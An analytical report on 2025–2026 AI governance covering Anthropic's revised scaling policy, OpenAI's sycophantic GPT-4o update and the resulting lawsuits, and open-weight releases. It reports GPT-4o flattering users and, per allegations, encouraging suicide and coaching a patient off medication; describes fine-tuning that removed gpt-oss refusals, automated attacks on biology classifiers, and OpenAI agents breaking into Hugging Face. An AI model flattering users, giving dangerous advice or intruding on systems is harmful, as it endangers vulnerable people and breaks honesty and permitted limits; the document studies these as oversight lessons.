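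By then, California, New York and the European Union required large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, as Anthropic had done voluntarily with its first RSP. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet these rules, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including practices that go beyond the law. Companies may keep the documents separate so that regulators don't hold them to everything they have promised voluntarily.

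### Whether Anthropic dropped its promise when it began to bind

Critics charged that Anthropic had kept the promise while it was easy to keep and dropped it when it might have had to stop. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" and listed it among the signs that the company was behaving like its competitors. He also complained that the compliance framework contains nothing binding about internal deployment. Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) concluded that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. He wrote that the company promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself which arguments are good.

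The dates give the charge some support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it published version 3, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic had also made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3. It narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, a revision it called minor.

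Anthropic does not really dispute the timing. It wrote that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels because it did not expect to be able to meet their requirements alone. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but thought this would undermine the intent of the policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, largely accepts that a company should be open about its limits if it would not keep its commitments in practice. But it also raises the concern that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

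Amodei replied to Calvin in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. He also listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, including its biology filters, its support for California's law and the months in which only selected partners could use its Mythos models. These examples show that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, but they do not replace the old promise, which outsiders valued because it let them know in advance what the company would do when stopping was expensive.

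New evidence explains part of the change. Anthropic learned how ambiguous the thresholds were only by running the tests, and it could not have known in 2023 how little governments would do. The difficulty of stopping state attackers was less new, because the company had expected from the start to need help with it, but the help had not come and the higher levels were close. The first policy was meant to provide a rule for just this situation, in which the danger is uncertain and competitors keep going. Anthropic may have been right that an unconditional rule was unwise. If so, it had been wrong to present the rule as a commitment, and it should expect people to trust its later commitments less.

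The reports have been more useful than some critics expected. METR, a non-profit that began as the Alignment Research Center's testing team, reviewed the section of the first Risk Report on automated research, where Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". After Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz admitted that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it could have withheld, some of it alarming. The reports make weaknesses in Anthropic's case easier to see, but they do not oblige it to stop.

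### The Roadmap, and a threshold met by forecast

In an October 2026 update to its Roadmap results, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met its safeguard-testing goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system to look for ways around its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with outside hackers, whom it pays for any they find. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human result in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the hackers had weeks or months.

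Other goals had less clear results. Anthropic had planned to study how it would work under extreme security, on isolated networks with matching physical protection. In May it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to move people to other security work. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of this goal, though it had not focused on physical protection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording, so readers can see what was left out.

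Anthropic also retired a goal about ensuring that Claude follows its "constitution", the company's document on how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Stopping the checks may be a sensible use of staff time, but under the Roadmap Anthropic sets its own goals, judges the results and can withdraw goals. Its new goals include a policy proposal on outside evaluators by 15 December 2026 and, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it has not published one.

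By then, Anthropic had faced the first serious test of the third version. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, probably because of AI. Gains compound, so doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. If computing power and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and at double the rate it is 9 × 9 = 81.

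In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR saw the unredacted report and calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures. In the example above, that would be a yearly gain of about 76 instead of 81. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic announced on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

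Acting on a forecast makes sense for this danger, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not disclose in the filing which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. The 2025 policy required safeguards at the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic promised not to continue without them. Under version 3, the threshold comes with the company's plans for monitoring, security and review, but no pause. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". Twenty days later, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, a step he described as voluntary, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

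## GPT-4o: a harm that only appeared in use (2025–2026)

The thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks concern catastrophes such as engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks. In April 2025, the month it revised its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI released an update with a much more ordinary fault. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic.

A sycophantic model flatters its users or agrees with them when this is against their interest. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that such a model pursues human approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the people who judge its answers rather than by giving better ones. The updated GPT-4o praised people too much and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating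 hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI first explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said little more than that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May and described the training and the release decision in detail. Willison (2025), a programmer, called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

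OpenAI updated GPT-4o with a method much like the one it had used for InstructGPT, which trains a model to write answers that get high scores. The score combined several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreement, so their feedback probably increased sycophancy further.

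A small change in how much each reward signal counts can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose, using invented figures, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up two-fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

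The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT followed OpenAI's instructions, whereas a user who gives a thumbs-up after being told that a bad idea is brilliant is judging the answer by a different standard.

### The decision to launch

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which use prepared questions and no live users. They covered mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help, though some covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI then ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users on the new model with those of users on the old one, and those who tried the new model seemed to like it.

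The company also had experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behavior. Some said it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had published ways to measure sycophancy, so OpenAI could have built a test.

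OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable trial results and the impressions of a few expert testers. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". The trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up and one of the trial's measures was how often users gave one. A good result could simply mean that the training had worked. The expert testers were not judging the model by its popularity, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

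### The withdrawal and the new rules

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal data clearly showed that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a great many people used the faulty model despite the quick reversal.

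In its second account, OpenAI announced several changes to how it approves updates:

- It would treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up) as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, improve its other offline tests and user trials, and measure better how well models follow the Model Spec.
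- It would give more weight to the impressions of people who test a model by talking to it.
- For some updates, it would first let volunteers try the model and comment on it.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance, because it expected users to notice little difference.

These changes address the actual mistakes, and the promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence might require OpenAI to hold back an update that users like. But the company did not say how sycophantic a model would have to be before it blocked the release, or who could overrule the testers.

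### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which many people had grown fond of. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Users protested online, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much the things people liked about GPT-4o mattered to them, and within days the company restored access for paying subscribers. It finally removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

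OpenAI had complete technical control of GPT-4o and still found it hard to withdraw. In little more than a year, the model had become entrenched in the way Collingridge had described, except that some of the dependence on it was emotional.

Bringing the model back was defensible. Many of the protesters probably just preferred its style, and losing it overnight could distress someone who had come to rely on it. A longer notice period would also have dealt with that problem. But OpenAI was again acting on what users liked, this time paying customers, three months after learning how misleading that could be.

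### How many users showed signs of distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of severe distress or dependence, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users:

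| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit signs) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. If the estimates are right, the total is between 1.2 million people (if the groups overlap completely) and just under 3 million (if they don't overlap at all).

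To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review them, and searched real conversations for matches. These conversations are so rare that the search has the same weakness as the GPT-2 detectors. If it flagged one healthy user in 1,000, it would wrongly count about 800,000 people a week, more than the entire estimate for psychosis and mania. It would also miss people who hide their distress. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives and that its figures might change materially.

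The estimates show that many vulnerable people were using ChatGPT, so its behaviour in these conversations matters even if it caused none of their problems. In May, OpenAI had written that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was something it "didn't see as much even a year ago". The estimates do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts also use chatbots, and OpenAI did not compare its users with people who don't use chatbots or with its own users in earlier months.

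OpenAI also had clinicians compare an updated GPT-5's answers with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations. They found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers about psychosis and other severe symptoms, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so these numbers are approximate.

The update had also improved on the original GPT-5. In OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, the original behaved as the company wanted in 27% of cases and the update in 92%. OpenAI had chosen conversations in which models were likely to fail, so ordinary users would have met far fewer bad answers. OpenAI built the test only after it had tried to replace GPT-4o with the original GPT-5 in August. It said it would now add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies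 to the standard tests it runs before each release.

By October, OpenAI had evidence that GPT-4o handled such conversations worse than its newest model, and kept GPT-4o available for more than three months longer. It reduced the risk by automatically sending sensitive conversations to safer models. Outsiders cannot tell how many conversations this system missed.

### The lawsuits

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first lawsuit of its kind against the company. The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family and encouraged him to end his life. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued in court that Adam's own "misuse" and "unauthorized use"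 of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

Other families sued that autumn, and the California courts consolidated 12 cases in one San Francisco court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' request, which discussed eight of the cases. Five of those eight concerned deaths of people aged between 16 and 48. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026.

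A central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, while a service provider is usually liable only if it was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families argue that it is a product and that OpenAI designed it to create emotional intimacy at the expense of safety.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. In a federal suit against OpenAI, his estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI wanted the judge to dismiss the suit because the mother's estate was already suing in a state court. On 13 April 2026 the judge let both cases continue because their claims differed, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either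 death.

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death that February. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK, they point out that the Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users cannot override, but gives its guidance against regulated medical advice less authority. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. Wan died the day before OpenAI retired GPT-4o. If the complaint is accurate, the model was giving dangerous advice during the extra months OpenAI had kept it available.

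The April 2025 update can explain very little of this. Raine died two weeks before it, and Soelberg and Wan died months after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The plaintiffs mostly blame GPT-4o as a whole, and some also blame later models, at least implicitly. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations that turned to the subject of suicide in late March. GPT-4o was no longer in the app by then, so those answers probably came from a newer model.

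These claims are all still allegations. The plaintiffs have records of many of the conversations, which can prove what the chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to prove what a person in despair would have done without ChatGPT.

### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI began reminding users to take breaks in early August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued, and introduced parental controls in September, a month after the suit. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). By then Florida had also sued OpenAI, and in the same month Meta reached a large settlement with state governments over teenagers' use of social media.

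On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI. The suits were separate but coordinated, and they shared lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and want courts to order changes in how it treats young users. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it already had protections for young people that many competing products lacked.

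These dates make it hard to tell how far OpenAI was acting on what it had learned and how far on fear of litigation. It knew by May 2025 that people were bringing ChatGPT their most personal problems, and the break reminders suggest it would have done something without a lawsuit, but the more substantial protections came after the first suit. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates did not separate teenagers from adults, so they cannot show whether the parental controls introduced a month earlier had helped.

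### Whether a smaller release would have found the problem

The April update is in some ways a good example of learning by deployment. Within days, users exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and OpenAI could correct it for everyone because the model ran on the company's servers. People had also begun to use ChatGPT as a confidant, which OpenAI had not planned and could hardly have discovered in a laboratory.

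But OpenAI had already tried a smaller release, which made the update look better. A small trial can miss rare failures by chance, but the flattery was common enough for ordinary users to notice over a weekend, so the trial very likely contained plenty of it. The trial measured users' approval, and a larger one that measured the same thing would only have made OpenAI more confident. A trial of the same size would probably have caught the flattery if OpenAI had checked a sample of the conversations for sycophancy, or asked users some days later whether the advice had been good.

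Emotional dependence and delusions are harder to find this way because they can take weeks or months to develop and affect a small share of users. By OpenAI's estimates, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, too few to compare two versions of a model. To detect a difference, OpenAI would need to follow a much larger group for much longer, and some of those people could come to harm during the trial.

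Those people would not have agreed to the risk, and the users who received the April update without an announcement had not agreed to it either. Some were children or seriously ill, and a person who is losing touch with reality will find it hard to notice that a chatbot is making it worse. OpenAI's plan to test some updates on volunteers partly answers this objection. However, volunteers are probably healthier and more sceptical than the people most at risk, so a trial limited to those who have agreed to the risk may be less likely to find the harm.

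Clinicians can avoid some of this by writing realistic conversations with imaginary patients and judging the model's replies, which puts nobody at risk. By October 2025, OpenAI was doing this on a large scale with more than 170 clinicians. It could have started earlier, since it had researchers working on emotional reliance before the April update.

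## Open weights: Meta and OpenAI reverse course (2015–2026)

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. OpenAI had been able to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update because that model ran on its own servers, but it cannot withdraw weights that others have downloaded. Meta was moving in the opposite direction. It had been publishing the weights of its Llama models for two years, but in the week before the gpt-oss release, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Meta launched a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, then returned to open weights that August with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer.

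### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. In its founding announcement, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The founders qualified this promise from the start by saying they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, 2015).

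In private, OpenAI's founders already expected to become less open. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who became OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Elon Musk and other founders that being less open would make sense as they got closer to building AI. He took "Open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, which did not require OpenAI to share the science. For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

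OpenAI made part of this expectation public in its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles. It still published most of its research, but it expected "safety and security concerns" to make it publish less. The passage does not mention commercial reasons. A year later, OpenAI created a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars, mostly from Microsoft. OpenAI delayed the release of the full GPT-2 for nine months and never published the weights of GPT-3, though it described GPT-3's design and training data in a detailed paper.

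### The secrecy about GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's design as well. The 98-page technical report left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

In interviews that week, Sutskever ranked competition above safety as a reason for the secrecy. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reports him saying that OpenAI mainly wanted to keep rivals from copying its achievement quickly. He told Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". A company has little to gain by admitting that its secrecy is mostly commercial, so his ranking is more believable than the usual official explanation.

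When asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it makes no sense to publish AGI if it will one day be extremely powerful, and he expected this to be "completely obvious to everyone" within a few years. But he had expected OpenAI to become less open since at least 2016, so the company had not learned this from GPT-4.

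He was more precise at Stanford University that April, saying that openness prevents a few companies from controlling a powerful technology and that publishing weaker models is "a great thing" (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023). But he said that publishing becomes obviously irresponsible once models reach some level of ability. He gave the example of an AI that could set up a biological laboratory by itself, including renting the space and hiring the technicians. He said the models of the time were below that level and the field was still in a "competitive phase". By his reasoning, safety did not yet require OpenAI to keep GPT-4 closed.

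The secrecy also had a safety drawback. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people who did not know what GPT-4 had learned from could not judge where it would fail. Sutskever agreed that outside study helps developers build safeguards, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this purpose. Others suspected OpenAI was hiding its training data to avoid copyright lawsuits. Sutskever said the data was technology like any other part of the model, but did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out having trained on pirated material.

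### DeepSeek and the "wrong side of history"

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. R1 performed nearly as well on many tests as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI was selling. A week later, Nvidia, whose processors most AI developers use, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

During a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January, a user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. He replied that the company was discussing it, and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Willison (2025) also quotes a part of the answer that many reports left out, in which Altman said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. In the same session, Altman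 said that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*.

At the end of March Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only part of the reason. They said that business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and that OpenAI found it harder to justify a fully closed approach as competitors caught up. All of these reasons are commercial. Two years before the announcement, Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, had predicted that everyone would soon see open-sourcing AI as unwise.

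### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models had mostly tested whether the finished model refused harmful requests. Such a test reveals little about the safety of a model that anyone can retrain. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that determined attackers could train away the refusals, and that the company could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. For the same reason, Altman had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests.

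Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could achieve. They imagined a skilled group with millions of dollars to spend on computing, which could retrain the larger gpt-oss model but not build one like it from scratch. They then did what such a group might do, in three stages:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it stayed about as capable as before.
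2. They trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology, using specialist data and a web browser.
3. They trained another copy on 264 hacking puzzles, in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text.

The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third danger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the model was far from the framework's threshold and they thought further training of this kind would not change that.

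The researchers compared the retrained copies with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. In biology, they also compared them with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Worse on professional-level puzzles; neither could break into the simulated networks without hints |
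| Open-weight models | Generally the best, but on most tests by a small margin or none | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better at long written answers about biological threats; worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No measured comparison, though OpenAI expected a professional to solve most of the tasks |

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already public, but would not significantly advance it.

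The copy of gpt-oss trained for hacking had improved little. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach too early. Developers were working hard to fix these weaknesses in all their models, so the result was reassuring about gpt-oss but much less so about later open models.

The researchers also found that a safeguard had less effect than they expected. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of several other biology collections. The researchers expected the model to do worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full collections, but it did about as well.

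METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. At their suggestion, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures and a new test whose questions were not available online. It published the recommendations it had acted on and its reasons for rejecting the three remaining urgent ones. OpenAI controlled what the reviewers saw, and their access included a one-hour discussion with the researchers, but this was still more scrutiny than most open-weight models had received.

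The study probably underestimates what a patient attacker could do, because the researchers had fairly small collections of specialist data, gave the model simple tools, and relied mostly on harmless substitutes for dangerous work. But their comparison with other open models overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss, because they retrained it and not the others. That strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk.

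### Comparing only with what is already available

Researchers call the extra harm that a new model makes possible its marginal risk. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than in its earlier releases. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to the lack of useful ways to intervene once the weights are public. That doesn't obviously follow, because a developer that cannot correct a mistake later has at least as much reason to worry about the total harm its model could do.

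Marginal risk depends on what other developers have already released. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. During testing, two other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that they had reached a similar level. Gpt-oss was no safer than before, but its release now looked less significant because similarly capable models were already available.

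A series of such decisions can lead to a level of risk that nobody would have chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open models become unacceptably dangerous at 100 points on a risk scale and the best one available scores 60. If every developer publishes any model that adds no more than 5 points, eight releases could bring the score to 100, though each developer could truthfully say that it added little. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

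OpenAI did apply an absolute test by checking that gpt-oss stayed below the High capability threshold. But such a limit stops the series only if developers keep to it after a competitor has crossed it, and the Preparedness Framework's clause on competitors might let OpenAI relax its own limit.

Test scores also don't show who can use a model. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one fits on a computer with 16 gigabytes. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 has about a trillion, so both need a server with several expensive processors. A model that is no more capable than its rivals but much cheaper to run lets more people use the same abilities. The researchers acknowledge that ease of use and retraining could matter, but they treated test scores as the only measure of added risk.

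The conclusion was probably right for gpt-oss, because the model was below a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance and similar abilities were available elsewhere. Even without retraining, it was significantly better than the other open models on one test of laboratory troubleshooting, but it fell short of the better human experts. The method is more worrying as a general rule, because new models can pass more easily as existing open models improve.

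### Llama and the case for open source

Meta came to champion open weights partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Vincent noted that the leak started the same arguments over openness as GPT-4's secrecy did a few weeks later.

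After the leak, Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, that July and allowed most businesses to use it. Meta called the model open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, objected that the licence still restricted use, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing for Open Source AI* reports.

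In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a long defence of Meta's open-weights policy with the release of Llama 3.1. Meta had built its apps for phones controlled by Apple, which could charge fees or block features, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He argued that if Llama became the industry standard, outside developers would improve the tools around it and Meta would benefit. Meta gave up little revenue by publishing the weights, because it made its money from advertising and did not sell access to models.

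He also argued that open models would be safer, partly because more people could examine them for accidental faults. He expected governments and large companies to prevail against deliberate misuse because they could run the same models on far more computers than a criminal could. He thought keeping weights secret would not stop hostile states, which could steal them. He wanted developers to judge a model by whether it made it easier to cause harm than a search engine already did.

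Outside inspection does help find faults, but Meta cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Theft by a hostile state is serious, but it gives the model to one government, not to everyone. The search engine comparison is another version of the marginal risk argument and has the same weakness.

The strength of the argument about defenders depends on the danger. It is plausible for cybersecurity, where a company can use AI to find and fix its own weaknesses. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, provided an example in July 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restricted cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). More computers would help much less against an engineered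 virus, since defenders would still need to develop, make and distribute a vaccine.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Meta said the researchers had no authorisation, but it could not take the model back. The episode was good evidence that written conditions do not restrain someone who already has the weights, though not of serious danger, because the model was old and weak.

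### Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer

Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything, and in 2024 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing its models if their abilities changed in a way that made doing so irresponsible. In February 2025 Meta turned this into a written framework, which committed it not to release a model that significantly helped someone carry out certain catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks until Meta had reduced the risk.

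Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out that April, and Meta postponed its largest version. Zuckerberg responded by creating a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and spending heavily to hire researchers for it. In mid-July the New York Times reported that senior members of the division had discussed abandoning the largest Llama 4 model and developing a closed one. Two weeks later Zuckerberg wrote in a short essay on "personal superintelligence" that such AI would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source.

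He did not mention any test result, and Llama 4 was weaker than Meta had hoped. A company can sensibly raise concerns about future models before it has a dangerous one, but Meta had known for years that it could not recall published weights. The more obvious changes in 2025 were that Meta had fallen behind and was spending far more to catch up. A company in that position has a reason to keep a successful model to itself, because rivals can study and build on anything it publishes.

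Meta kept Muse Spark, the first model from the new division, closed when it launched in April 2026. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that the 30-billion-parameter model can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics processor, and that Meta designed it for software agents that run continuously. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence is more permissive than Llama's, and the model is less than a tenth the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model.

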